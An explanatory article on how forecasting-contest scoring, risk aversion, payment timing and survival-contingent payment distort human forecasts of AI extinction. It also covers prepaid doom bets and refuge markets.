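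Sempere and Lawsen also simulated contests of ten yes-or-no questions, with 35 forecasters and five winning places. The most successful group were skilled forecasters who changed their answer to the question closest to 50% to either 0% or 100% at random. Honest skilled forecasters did worst, behind even the unskilled ones, whose errors varied enough for a few of them to get lucky. As *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) explains, a forecaster who needs to finish first may accept a lower average score in exchange for more variable scores.

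Adding more questions does not always restore honesty, although many organisers assume it will. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*. In their example, one expert knows whether each event has a 10% or a 90% chance, while the other forecasters know nothing and report 50%. The expert is far ahead, so the main danger is a run of bad luck. With 32 or more events, the expert is more likely to win by reporting 30% and 70% instead of the true 10% and 90%, because this makes the score less variable.

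Forecasters who are behind have the opposite incentive, to take long shots. Two well-matched rivals who are unsure of each other's ability report roughly what they believe. An analyst therefore needs to know how each forecaster saw their own chances of winning to decide whether to correct a report, and in which direction.

Luck also matters over more questions than most people would expect. According to *Who has the best probabilities?*, a forecaster who is always ten percentage points off beats a perfect one 16% of the time over 100 questions and 2% over 400. Luck can also decide the ranking when events are unlikely. If events are independent and each has a 5% chance, someone who always reports 0 gets a better Brier score than a perfect forecaster 36% of the time over 20 questions and 12% over 100.

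Sempere and Lawsen found another flaw, which pushes forecasts of sudden events upwards. In 2021 the forecasting site Good Judgment Open averaged each forecaster's Brier score over the days until a question closed. If the event happened early, the average covered only the days before it. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in the first two weeks of a year-long question and can't happen later. The scores from those two weeks make up the whole average if the event happens, but only two fifty-seconds of it if it doesn't. A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 74% during those weeks. For an event with a 1% chance of happening on one particular day of a two-year question, and no chance on any other, the best report for that day is 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen print 99.86%, because they entered 1% into their formula as 1.) Metaculus avoids this by averaging over the full planned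 length of the question, with a score of zero for the time after an early resolution.

### Metaculus and the squared score

Metaculus splits each prize pool among forecasters based on their peer scores. A forecaster's peer score on a question is 100 times the difference between their log score and the average log score of everyone else. Metaculus adds up each forecaster's peer scores and pays them in proportion to the square of the total, or nothing if the total is negative. In tournaments that end after 1 June 2025, any prize that would be below $50 goes to forecasters with higher scores instead.

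With only one question, this rule would bring back the ten-forecaster contest. If nine people reported 5% and one reported 0.1%, the tenth would have the only positive total whenever nothing happened, and would take the whole pool. But Metaculus describes the rule as "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions, and the algebra supports this. If a forecaster has S points from other questions and scores x on this one, the prize is proportional to

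(S + x)² = S² + 2Sx + x².

When S is large, the middle term matters most, and it rises linearly with the peer score. When S is small, the last term, which rewards extreme results, matters more. The loss from an extremely bad result is limited because a negative total earns nothing.

To see how large S has to be, suppose a forecaster and all their rivals believe the probability is 5%, and the rivals report 5%. The table shows how the forecaster's expected prize changes if they report 0.1% instead. It assumes that the forecaster is sure of their other points and that their share of the pool is small.

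| Points from other questions | Change in expected prize from reporting 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 50 | +15% |
| 150 | +1.5% |
| 194 | 0 |
| 500 | −2.8% |
| 1,000 | −2.2% |

A forecaster with 50 points has an even better gamble in the other direction, which is to report 99.9%. This usually leaves them with nothing, but if the catastrophe happens their total jumps to about 350, and the average prize more than doubles. Above 194 points, neither gamble raises the average prize. Metaculus gives the median peer score on yes-or-no questions as +2, and a forecaster who averaged that would need 97 questions to reach 194 points.

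Catastrophe questions are hard to fit into this scheme because they are few and closely related. Deaths from AI by 2050, deaths by 2100 and the loss of human control all depend largely on how capable and controllable AI systems become. If ten questions each had a 5% chance of resolving yes and always resolved the same way, a forecaster with fewer than about 1,940 points from unrelated questions would benefit from reporting 0.1% on all ten.

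Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*, point out that perfectly correlated questions carry no more information than one. They also give an example in which a hidden cause gives every event the same probability, either 25% or 75%. Nobody can know which, so the right forecast for each event is 50%. In a long contest, if one person reports 25% on every question and another reports 75%, one of them will almost always beat the forecaster who correctly reports 50%.

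Metaculus reduces the weight of highly correlated questions. In the example of ten identical questions, giving each a tenth of the normal weight would bring the threshold back down to 194. But someone has to judge how closely the questions are related, and there are no past catastrophes to estimate this from. Lower weights also leave the tournament with fewer effective questions, so it needs more unrelated ones to encourage honest forecasts.

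The $50 minimum makes the payout jump from nothing to $50, so a forecaster heading for 90 points and $45 would receive nothing. By reporting 0.1% instead of 5% on one more question, they would reach 95 points and just over $50 in 95% of cases.

### Drawing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that if reports and outcomes alone determine the winner, honesty can't always be strictly better than every alternative. A contest with m yes-or-no questions has 2^m possible combinations of outcomes. With the rivals' reports held fixed, each report wins for some of these combinations and loses for the rest. There are finitely many ways to divide the combinations into wins and losses, but infinitely many possible reports, so two different reports must win in exactly the same cases. A forecaster who believes one of them has the same chance of winning by submitting the other.

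Their solution is to bring in chance. In a contest with n forecasters, each one wins the prize with probability

1/n + (1/n)(R − the average R of the others),

where R is a proper score between 0 and 1, such as one minus the Brier score. The idea of measuring each forecaster against the others' average comes from Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*. The probabilities add up to 1, since one forecaster's gain is the others' loss. None can be negative, because two scores between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1. A forecaster's report affects only their own R, so the report with the best expected score also gives the best chance of winning. With several questions, the organiser averages the probabilities, and honesty remains best even if the questions are perfectly correlated.

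The subtraction is essential because, without it, the total number of tickets depends on the outcome, and forecasters can gain by misreporting their beliefs. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, tickets are proportional to scores, and a forecaster who thinks an event is 50% likely faces a rival who always reports 100%. The forecaster wins 71% of the time by reporting 50% and 74% of the time by reporting 80%. Sempere and Lawsen also suggest a lottery with tickets that depend on the score, but they don't specify the formula.

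Keeping forecasters honest requires leaving the prize mostly to luck. With n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster among forty wins at most one time in twenty. The score must also be bounded, which rules out the log score. If ten forecasters compete for a $10,000 prize under the Brier score, each has the same weak incentive to be accurate about probabilities near zero as if they were paid $1,000 times one minus their score.

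Witkowski and colleagues' other version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough questions, the best forecaster is almost certain to win, but honest reporting is the best strategy only if forecasters believe the questions are independent. The number of questions needed grows slightly faster than the number of forecasters. A mechanism from *Efficient Competitions* needs far fewer questions, because the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters, but the reports are only approximately honest. Frongillo and colleagues show that this mechanism still works when questions are correlated, though the number of questions it needs rises with the square of the number that are correlated with one another.

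In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) say they know of no meaningful competition that has used either kind of lottery. They think one reason is that organisers want the same forecasts to produce the same winner every time. They propose scoring each forecaster against the best combination of the other forecasters' predictions, which is less noisy than the outcome. They have not proved that honesty is the best strategy under this method, and finding the best combination still requires resolved questions.

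A lottery also doesn't remove the prestige of a high rank. Good Judgment recruits superforecasters from the top 2% on its open site, and companies hire people who do well on Kaggle. If the title is worth more to forecasters than the money, they will still try to rank highly. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping the winners anonymous, though the organiser might then have to pay them more.

### Forecasters who dislike risk

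Paying everyone in proportion to their score avoids the problems of paying by rank, but it makes each forecast a gamble, and most people dislike gambles. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who earns 100 times one minus the Brier score and believes that a project has a 75% chance of success. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. Reporting 50% pays 75 either way, and a cautious enough analyst will prefer that.

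Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, prove that on yes-or-no questions, the best report for a risk-averse forecaster lies between their belief and 50% under all the usual proper scores. For the log score and one standard model of risk aversion, they show that the best odds to report are the odds the forecaster believes, raised to the power 1/(1 + αb), where α measures the forecaster's dislike of risk and b is the number of dollars per unit of log score.

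The table uses α = 0.001, which describes someone who would swap a coin flip for $1,000 for a certain $380.

| Belief | Report at $10 per unit | Report at $100 per unit | Report at $1,000 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.1% | 4.1% | 15% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 101 |

At the highest stakes, a forecaster who believes the risk is 3% would report five times that, and one who believes it is 1 in 10,000 would report about a hundred times that. Someone who believes it is 99.99%, as Yampolskiy does, would report 99%. Smaller stakes reduce the distortion in this model, but also the reward for being careful. In another common model, where people's dislike of a gamble depends on its size relative to their wealth, Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller find that rescaling the payments can make no difference.

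An organiser who knows how much a forecaster dislikes risk can adjust the payments so that honesty is best again. Liu and Saona work out these payments for the model used in the table. They also find that a rule that works for every degree of risk aversion must pay a fixed amount if the outcome the forecaster called more likely happens, and a smaller fixed amount if it doesn't, apart from some freedom in how it treats reports of complete certainty. On a question about extinction, such a rule would reveal only whether the forecaster thinks extinction is more likely than not.

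Liu and Saona then look for the rule with upper and lower limits on payments that gives a forecaster the strongest incentive to do research before reporting. The best rule pays the same for every report below the probability everyone started with. If that probability was 3%, a forecaster whose research pointed to 1 in 10,000 would earn no more by reporting it than by reporting 1%. An organiser with a limited budget may therefore have to choose between rewarding research and rewarding precision about very low probabilities.

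In theory, lottery tickets solve the problem of unknown risk attitudes. *Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality* (Schlag and van der Weele, 2013) turns the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. Risk aversion then doesn't affect what forecasters report, as with Kiefer's single prize for reporting quantiles. For the same reason, it doesn't restrain the ten forecasters who compete for one indivisible prize.

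The experimental evidence is mixed. Schlag and van der Weele cite an experiment by Olivier Armantier and Nicolas Treich in which people paid by a Brier-type score gave overly cautious reports, as the theory predicts. They also cite several studies in which people paid in lottery tickets behaved more as if they were indifferent to risk, but an earlier study they cite, by Reinhard Selten and colleagues, has a title that says binary lotteries "do even worse" than money.

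## When the forecaster is paid only if the world survives

The incentives described so far depend on the forecaster being alive to collect the prize and someone being there to pay it. An AI catastrophe could prevent both in exactly the cases where a high forecast turned out to be right. A forecaster who cares only about the payment therefore has a reason to report a lower probability than they believe.

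Suppose an organiser uses a proper score S(r, o), with higher as better. If the event doesn't happen, the organiser always pays. If it does, the forecaster collects with probability s. For a belief p and a report r, the expected payment is

ps × S(r, 1) + (1 − p) × S(r, 0).

The cases without payment drop out, because the forecaster gets nothing in them whatever they reported. Dividing by ps + 1 − p, which the report can't change, turns the two weights into probabilities that add up to 1. The first of them is

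q = ps/(ps + 1 − p).

The forecaster now has the same problem as someone who believes q and always collects, so any proper score makes q the best report. Its odds are

q/(1 − q) = s × p/(1 − p).

The forecaster should report the odds they believe multiplied by s, the chance of collecting payment if the event happens. Someone who believes the risk is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and has a 50% chance of collecting after the event should report odds of 1 to 18, or 5.3%. Someone who believes 3% and has a 10% chance of collecting should report 0.31%. If s is zero, the best report is zero for any belief below 100%.

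| Belief | Best report if s = 0.5 | Best report if s = 0.1 | Best report if s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 99.98% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 50% | 33% | 9.1% | 1% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 3% | 1.5% | 0.31% | 0.03% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |

An analyst who knew s could recover a forecaster's belief by dividing the reported odds by s. But s is a private guess that probably differs between forecasters, and if it is zero, the reported odds are zero whatever the forecaster believes.

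The calculation started from 3%, the experts' median for AI extinction by 2100, and its result of 0.31% is close to the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. This match is no evidence that the superforecasters really believed 3%, because some value of s will turn any higher number into any lower one (here it is about 0.12). Both groups also took part in the same tournament. For this incentive to explain the gap between them, the experts would have had to ignore it while the superforecasters followed it. The calculation shows how large the effect could be, but not whether it occurred.

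The odds formula is a special case of a result about weighted scores. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that when a proper score is multiplied by a weight that depends on the outcome, the best report is the believed distribution times that weight, rescaled to add up to 1. On a question about deaths, the weight might be the share of people still alive to collect. The forecaster who gave 0.6% to between 1 and 10 million deaths and 0.02% to everyone dying would then report about 0.6% for the first and zero for the second. That zero removes 1.6 million expected deaths from a total of between 2.0 and 5.3 million.

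Public attention can push the other way, because people look up old forecasts after a disaster and forget them otherwise. Lerch and colleagues simulated a good forecaster and an alarmist who always forecast far too high. The alarmist's average error was about four times the good forecaster's over all cases, but smaller over the most extreme 5% of outcomes (1.16 against 1.35). A forecaster who expects five times as much attention if a catastrophe happens, and cares about nothing else, should report 13% when they believe the probability is 3%. This incentive applies only to catastrophes that leave people alive to look up the forecasts.

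### What a dollar is worth afterwards

Even if the organiser is certain to pay, s can differ from 1, because an extra dollar may be worth more or less to the forecaster if the event happens than if it doesn't. If the payment is small, its value to the forecaster is roughly the number of dollars times the value of one extra dollar. The expected value of a report then has the same form as before, with s equal to the value of an extra dollar if the event happens divided by its value if it doesn't.

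This ratio can be above 1. In a common model, a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. A forecaster who would lose nine tenths of their wealth in a catastrophe, but could still buy food with the rest, would therefore value a dollar ten times as much afterwards. If they believe the probability of catastrophe is 3%, they should report 24%. If money could no longer buy anything, s is zero again.

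The same model also applies to forecasts of events that aren't disasters. Suppose an AI researcher thinks there is a 60% chance of some breakthrough by 2030, and owns enough shares in AI companies that the breakthrough would quadruple their wealth. A dollar would be worth a quarter as much to them after the breakthrough, so their best report falls to 27%.

Paying less doesn't solve this. The statistician Bruno de Finetti argued that an organiser could ignore people's attitudes to money if the payments were small enough. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, found that the rest of the expert's wealth must also be independent of the event. Hardly anyone's wealth is independent of whether AI ends civilisation.

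The experiment with a Brier-type score that Schlag and van der Weele cite, Armantier and Treich's *Eliciting Beliefs* (2010), also tested the effect of such stakes. Its 301 participants, current and former students in Burkina Faso, bet on rolls of two ten-sided dice under a score that paid up to 4,000 CFA francs, or about $9. Some also received a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened. Because the bonus made them richer in that case, a cautious person should have reported a lower probability to earn more from the score if the event didn't happen.

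People reported lower probabilities for most events with a true chance above 25%, and the larger bonus lowered their reports further. The reductions were smaller than the theory predicted. The bonus had no obvious effect for events with chances of 3% and 5%. Most forecasts of AI extinction also lie at the bottom of the scale, although an $18 bonus is a poor proxy for the stakes of extinction.

Access to an outside bet can distort forecasts more than a fixed stake does. In Armantier and Treich's theory, a cautious forecaster who can also bet on the event should report the probability implied by the bet's odds for a whole range of beliefs. The forecaster acts on their belief through the bet and uses the score as insurance against losing it. If a winning bet doubles the stake, for example, the report would be 50% throughout that range. Participants offered such bets followed this prediction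 only partly. They bet heavily on likely events and lowered their forecasts of them, but their reports still rose with the true probability.

### Why lottery tickets don't help

Paying in lottery tickets deals with risk aversion, at least in theory, but it doesn't make the prize equally valuable in both outcomes. If winning is worth a tenth as much after the event, s is 0.1 and the odds formula applies unchanged. If the event is extinction, winning is worth nothing afterward, so s is 0.

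*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) compares lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes (which pay a fixed sum if the event happens) as ways to elicit probabilities. Lotteries get honest answers from people with any attitude to risk, but only if those people have no other stake in the event. If they do, all three methods can fail.

In theory, an insurance game could get around this problem. Bayesian forecasters play it before they learn anything relevant to the question. Once they reach an equilibrium, they act as if a lottery ticket were worth the same whatever happens, and as if they had all started from the same known probability. A proper score paid in tickets then gets them to report that probability, updated on what each has learned since. But people who forecast AI risk have been reading about it for years, so it is too late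 for them to play. The game also has to compensate players in the bad outcome, and no insurer can do that after extinction.

*Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* (Karni, 1999) proposes an experimental design for people who value money differently depending on the event. But Armantier and Treich cite a proof by Edi Karni and Zvi Safra that no method can guarantee unbiased answers when the experimenter can't observe the stakes, even with several experiments and full knowledge of how the person values money. Extinction poses a more basic problem, because a forecaster who can't benefit from payments after the event has no reason to prefer one to another, and their choices between those payments can't reveal a probability. The reward has to reach them beforehand, as in a prepaid bet, or help them through the disaster, as a place in a refuge might.

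### Questions that don't mention extinction

The same incentive distorts forecasts of ordinary events that make extinction more or less likely. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can, by some date. They also expect a third of the worlds with AGI, and none of the others, to end before they are paid. Then s is two thirds, so odds of 3 to 2 become 1 to 1, and the forecaster expects to score best by reporting 50%.

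The 50% is the forecaster's honest estimate of the probability of AGI among the worlds in which they are paid, rather than among all possible worlds. Out of 100 possible worlds, 40 get AGI and survive, and 40 never get AGI. The forecaster is paid in those 80 worlds, and half of them have AGI.

The forecaster has an incentive to overstate the probability of events that make extinction less likely. If they see a 30% chance of a treaty that would prevent catastrophe, and expect a fifth of the worlds without it to end before payment, they should report 35%. A tournament could therefore make AGI look less likely and effective regulation look more likely, even if none of its questions are about extinction.

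Some traders have made the same argument about prediction markets, concluding that the price of such a contract should settle at the event's probability given that the world survives, which is 50 cents for the AGI contract. But the usual model gets this result by treating extinction as if it refunded the trader's stake. That assumption doesn't matter for a forecaster who earns a score, because they have staked nothing, but it does for a trader, who has given up money they could have spent before extinction.

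Without the refund, a contract on AGI pays $1 in 40 of the 100 worlds, so the trader should pay at most 40 cents for it, ignoring interest. The opposite contract also pays in 40 worlds, so it too is worth 40 cents, and buying it makes sense only if the AGI contract costs more than 60 cents. The threat of extinction therefore leaves this trader with no reason to trade at any price between 40 and 60 cents, a range with their actual belief at one end, rather than pulling the price to 50 cents. The refund model would be right for someone who could borrow the stake and repay it only after the contract resolved, since extinction would also cancel the debt.

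The effect also depends on timing. If the AGI contract paid out the next morning and any catastrophe would take months, almost every winner would collect and s would be close to 1. Over a single year, the effect is small even in the refund model. A contract on an event with a 9% chance that cut the year's extinction risk from 3% to 0.2% would be worth less than 9.3 cents, compared with 9 cents without the effect. Interest on tied-up money can move a one-year price by more than ten times that difference.

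### Late payments and early ones

People often confuse the long wait for payment on questions about 2100 with the risk of never being paid. At 4% interest, $1,000 in 74 years is worth about $55 today. If the organiser pays in 2100 whatever happens, this discounting reduces the payment for each outcome by the same factor. The forecaster's best report therefore doesn't change, but the incentive to give it is weaker. For example, under a $1,000 Brier score, someone who believes 3% but reports zero loses 90 cents in expectation, which is worth about 5 cents today.

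Old age works the same way. A forecaster who is 60 in 2026 won't collect in 2100 whether or not the event happens. The value of s depends on the chance of collecting if the event happens divided by the chance of collecting if it doesn't.

Delay does change the best report if one answer is paid sooner than the other. A question about catastrophe by 2100 can resolve "yes" in 2050, but it can't resolve "no" until the end. If the organiser pays as soon as the answer is known, a payment in 2050 is worth about seven times as much today as one in 2100. For a forecaster who expects any catastrophe to come in 2050 and is sure of surviving it, s is about 7. If they believe the risk is 3%, they do best by reporting 18%. If they thought they had only a 1 in 7 chance of surviving to collect the 2050 payment, the two effects would cancel and their best report would be 3%.

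Questions that ask for a date have the same weakness. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, prove that under the continuous ranked probability score, an impatient forecaster who is paid when the event happens has an incentive to shift their whole forecast earlier. By their formula, someone who thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time from 2026 to 2100, and who discounts the future at 4% a year, should report a median of about 2042 instead of their true median of 2063.

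Metaculus' rule of counting zeros after an early resolution solves another problem, the flaw that Sempere and Lawsen found on Good Judgment Open. Metaculus' example is a question about whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only in 2030. Without the zeros, forecasters could gain by entering almost 100% at first and lowering it later.

The odds formula gives the size of that gain. For the event with a 10% chance of happening in the first two weeks of a year, stopping the average early gave those weeks 26 times as much weight if the event happened. Odds of 1 to 9 therefore became 26 to 9, a probability of 74%. If the average instead includes zeros through the end of the year, the weighting factor s returns to 1.

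But forecasters still receive their points soon after a "yes", while those who were right about "no" have to wait until the closing date. Under this rule, an impatient forecaster therefore still has a reason to report too high a probability.

### Do forecasters respond?

Hoga and Lehmann looked for signs of this impatience in Metaculus data. They compared 775 questions that resolved on a fixed date, such as elections, with 798 that could resolve early only if the event happened. In the main analysis, they took 202 forecasters who had answered at least 40 questions of each kind, compared each person's forecasts across the two kinds, and reweighted the forecasts to balance the topics.

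Forecasts were too high on the questions that could resolve early. When forecasters said 25%, the event happened 23.2% of the time on fixed-date questions and 17.1% on the others. For events that happened 70% of the time, the fitted model implies average forecasts of about 70% on fixed-date questions and 79% on the others.

Impatience seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Moving from 70% to 79% multiplies the odds by about 1.6. The average forecast in the data looked only 227 days ahead. Even if a "yes" always brought the points 227 days sooner, impatience could explain that shift only if forecasters valued points a year away at less than half as much as points today. Some people may be that impatient, but they may also expect too much to happen too soon.

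Hoga and Lehmann think a mental bias of this sort is implausible, because forecasts were too low on a small set of questions that asked whether something would *not* happen. That is evidence against a general lean towards "yes", but not against a tendency to expect too much change, which would also make forecasts too high on "Will it happen?" and too low on "Will it not happen?". None of this tests the effect of knowing they might never be paid, which would push forecasters' answers in the opposite direction.

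*The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the 2022 results, argues that incentives can't explain the gap between superforecasters and experts. It points out that most of the prize money was for other things, such as persuasive arguments, intermediate events and predictions of other people's forecasts. The organisers mostly asked people with good records for their honest impressions, and at probabilities this low, the gain from adjusting an answer was too small to be worth the effort.

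Suppose a forecaster believes the risk of extinction is 3% and is certain they could never collect payment after extinction. Under a Brier score that pays up to $1,000, they maximize their expected payment by reporting zero, but this earns them only 87 cents more on average than reporting 3%.

Concern for reputation offers only limited protection against this bias, because forecasters can't benefit from their reputation after extinction either. Anyone who looks back after 2100 at a forecast of extinction by that date will live in a world that survived. A forecaster who wants later generations to think them sensible therefore has the same reason to say zero as one who wants the money, and may care far more about reputation than money. Reputation among living colleagues doesn't depend on the outcome, and could push forecasts up or down, depending on whether those colleagues admire alarm or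 calm.

Forecasters' honesty is the better defence against these distortions. Hoga and Lehmann cite research showing that people strongly prefer to be honest and to look honest, and they suspect that this kept the distortions in their data well below what the incentives would justify. People in the dice experiment also shifted their answers less than the theory predicted. On present evidence, prize money probably had little effect on the tournament's extinction forecasts, but nobody has measured the effect of reputation.

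Hoga and Lehmann call for a controlled experiment on delay, and one on missing payments would be just as easy to run. An organiser could ask several groups about dice or next month's weather, and tell each group that if the event happens, a random draw will cancel half, nine tenths or all of its payments. The odds formula gives the best report for each group, so the results would show how much of the predicted shift people make, and whether they make it for events with a 3% chance as well as a 30% chance.

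In a second experiment, forecasters could estimate the probability of AI-caused extinction itself. Half would receive a flat fee in advance, and the other half a payment that depended on their score. If being paid only on survival affects forecasts, the second group should give lower probabilities, and the gap should shrink for a catastrophe that most people would survive. Forecasts vary so much that 80 people would barely be enough to detect a tenfold shift, while 320 would halve the margin of error. As of late 2026, no one seems to have run either experiment.

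For now, a flat fee is a reasonable choice for questions about extinction. Armantier and Treich found that people paid a fixed sum gave less biased but noisier forecasts than people paid by score. Asking more people reduces noise but doesn't remove a shared bias.

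## Paying before the outcome is known

Forecasters receive a flat fee before any catastrophe, but the amount doesn't depend on what they report. In a prepaid bet, the person who doubts the catastrophe pays first, and the person who expects it repays a larger sum if the world survives. The person who expects the catastrophe therefore also gets money early, and both sides have a reason to act on their beliefs.

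### $100 in 2017 against $200 in 2030

The economist Bryan Caplan made the best-known bet of this kind in January 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. Under the terms in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan paid $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless nonaligned AI (roughly, AI that doesn't share human aims) ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans still live on the Earth's surface then, so the bet covers extinction but not a catastrophe that kills 90% of people.

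Suppose the doubter pays A now and the pessimist repays R, in today's money, after n years if the world survives. Someone who believes the probability of extinction is p, and who discounts future money at a real interest rate r (the rate after inflation), values the repayment today at

(1 − p)R/(1 + r)^n.

The bet is fair when this equals A, which gives the break-even probability

p = 1 − (1 + r)^n × A/R.

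The doubter expects to gain if their probability is below this threshold, and the pessimist expects to gain if theirs is above it. In the bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky, A/R is one half and n is 13.

| Real interest rate | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 3% | 27% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

At a 2% discount rate, someone who puts the risk at 30% and someone who puts it at 1 in a million would both take Caplan's side. The bet shows only whether each person's estimate is above or below 35%.

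A bet paid in advance often doesn't reveal what the payer believes about AI risk. Caplan paid $100 up front in a bet that returns $200 after 13 years if the world survives. He calls it primarily a bet that real interest rates stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in that time. If he would otherwise have saved the $100, extinction would make the savings as worthless as the bet. If the world survives, an account earning 2% would pay only $129, so the bet beats the account whatever he believes about AI.

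In the comments on Caplan's post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. A pessimist who can borrow from a bank at 3% above inflation gets a better deal there than from Caplan, however sure they are that the world will end. The break-even formula works for people who would otherwise spend the money, or who can't borrow it elsewhere.

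Yudkowsky also wanted to put Caplan's winning streak on the side of human survival. He explained in the comments that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning. He stressed that his bet with Caplan did not necessarily reflect a strong belief about the date.

### A premium too small to see

In principle, the two sides could set the repayment so that the threshold fell between 0.4% and 3%. At a real rate of 2%, $100 grows to $129.36 in 13 years. The fair repayment is $129.88 for someone who puts the risk over those years at 0.4%, and $133.36 for someone who puts it at 3%. For someone who puts it at 1 in 10,000, the fair repayment is $129.37, about a cent more than for someone who thinks extinction is impossible.

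The $3.48 difference between the 0.4% and 3% bettors is equivalent to a change of about 0.2 percentage points in the annual interest rate. The real interest rate on 30-year US government bonds has moved much more than that. It averaged 0.7% in 2022, according to the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, and was around 3% in August 2026, according to Robertson's (2026) *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*. Two people who agreed exactly about AI could easily disagree by more than 0.2 points about which rate to use.

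A 3% chance that the borrower will default in 2030 raises the fair repayment as much as a 3% chance that nobody will be alive to pay. One commenter on Caplan's post thought the most important factor in the bet's value was whether both parties, or their estates, would remember it and bother to settle. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky's creditworthiness might depend on how AI develops.

Prepaid bets are more useful for testing claims of near-certain doom, because the repayment can then be many times the payment. A third commenter reported paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 in exchange for a promise of $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a nonaligned superintelligent AI and the world survives. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky expects to gain from this bet if he thinks the chance of both happening is below 1%. But someone who thought nobody would ever build such an AI would accept the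 same terms.

### Larger bets and the trouble with collateral

In 2024 Vasco Grilo, who donates to animal welfare charities, gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. In exchange, Greg Colbourn, a supporter of PauseAI, agreed to pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation of Grilo's choice if Colbourn or any of his heirs are still alive at the end of 2027. That would be a return of about 21% a year above inflation over the bet's three years and eight months.

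Grilo compared the bet with global shares, which he expected to return 5% a year above inflation. At that rate, the bet breaks even if the chance of extinction before the deadline is about 40%. Colbourn put that chance at a little under 50%, while Grilo put the risk of extinction at about 1 in 10 million a year. Their estimates differed by a factor of about a million, but the same bet would still have suited Grilo if he had put the chance at 35%.

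The bet has no collateral, and the two men signed it informally. Colbourn considered offering a house as security but heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. He also considered leaving the money with a third party or in a cryptocurrency contract, which would have tied up much more than the amount owed. Grilo expected to get about 90% of the bet's possible benefits. The 10% he allowed for things going wrong is more than three times the AI experts' median probability of AI extinction by 2100.

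Colbourn later accepted a second bet. Caplan (2026) announced it in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* as the first offer to match Yudkowsky's. Caplan paid $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. The money doubles in less than four years, so the break-even probability at a 2% real rate is about 46%. As of December 2026, none of these repayments is due yet.

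Yudkowsky was among those who objected that a pessimist gains nothing from such a bet if they have to set the repayment aside. Suppose Colbourn had received €10,000 and locked up €20,000 to secure the repayment. If the world ended, he would have had €10,000 less to use beforehand than if he had never bet. If it survived, he would end up €10,000 poorer, apart from any interest. Without security, the pessimist can use the money, but the doubter risks not being repaid.

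A house might avoid this problem, because its owner can live in it until the end but can't easily spend it. The pessimist could also plan to repay out of later income, but a lender would have to trust that the income would exist in an economy that AI may have transformed. Colbourn said €10,000 might help PauseAI prevent a catastrophe, so it was worth far more to him in 2024 than €20,000 at the end of 2027. He also expected his investments to more than double if the world survived, and he wanted the publicity.

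These are good reasons to accept the bet, but they make it a worse measure of belief. Critics pointed out that Colbourn could have borrowed more cheaply. He replied that banks had turned him down because of his irregular income, though he could get loans backed by cryptocurrency at about 10% a year. Someone who pays roughly twice that rate for a public bet is probably paying partly for the publicity. Caplan says he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years, and thinks they would if they took their own view seriously. But a person who sees a 50% chance of extinction would still have to repay the debt in the other half of cases.

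### Tickets to a refuge

In *Refuge Markets*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson proposed rewarding traders with places in a shelter instead of money. He imagined a refuge hidden in a mine, with years of food and power, 40 expert hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers, ten technicians and 30 amateurs. Traders would buy and sell tickets that each gave the holder one of the amateur places for a fixed period. Money may buy nothing after a disaster, but a place in the refuge becomes more valuable as the disaster approaches, so traders have a reason to pay for it in advance.

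The price of a ticket would also depend on interest rates, general wealth and the local economy. In *Compare Refuge, Resort* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson suggested removing these influences by pairing each refuge with a resort that offers an equally basic life but little protection. One such pair would be a cheap airport hotel and a shelter dug underneath it. The measure of risk is the number of resort tickets needed to buy one refuge ticket for the same date.

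Suppose a week at the resort is worth $500, and a buyer would pay $1 million to be in the refuge instead if disaster struck that week. A 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster adds $100 to the value of the refuge ticket, so it should trade for 1.2 resort tickets. A 1 in a million chance adds only $1, and the ratio falls to 1.002. If higher interest rates halve the price of both tickets, the ratio doesn't change.

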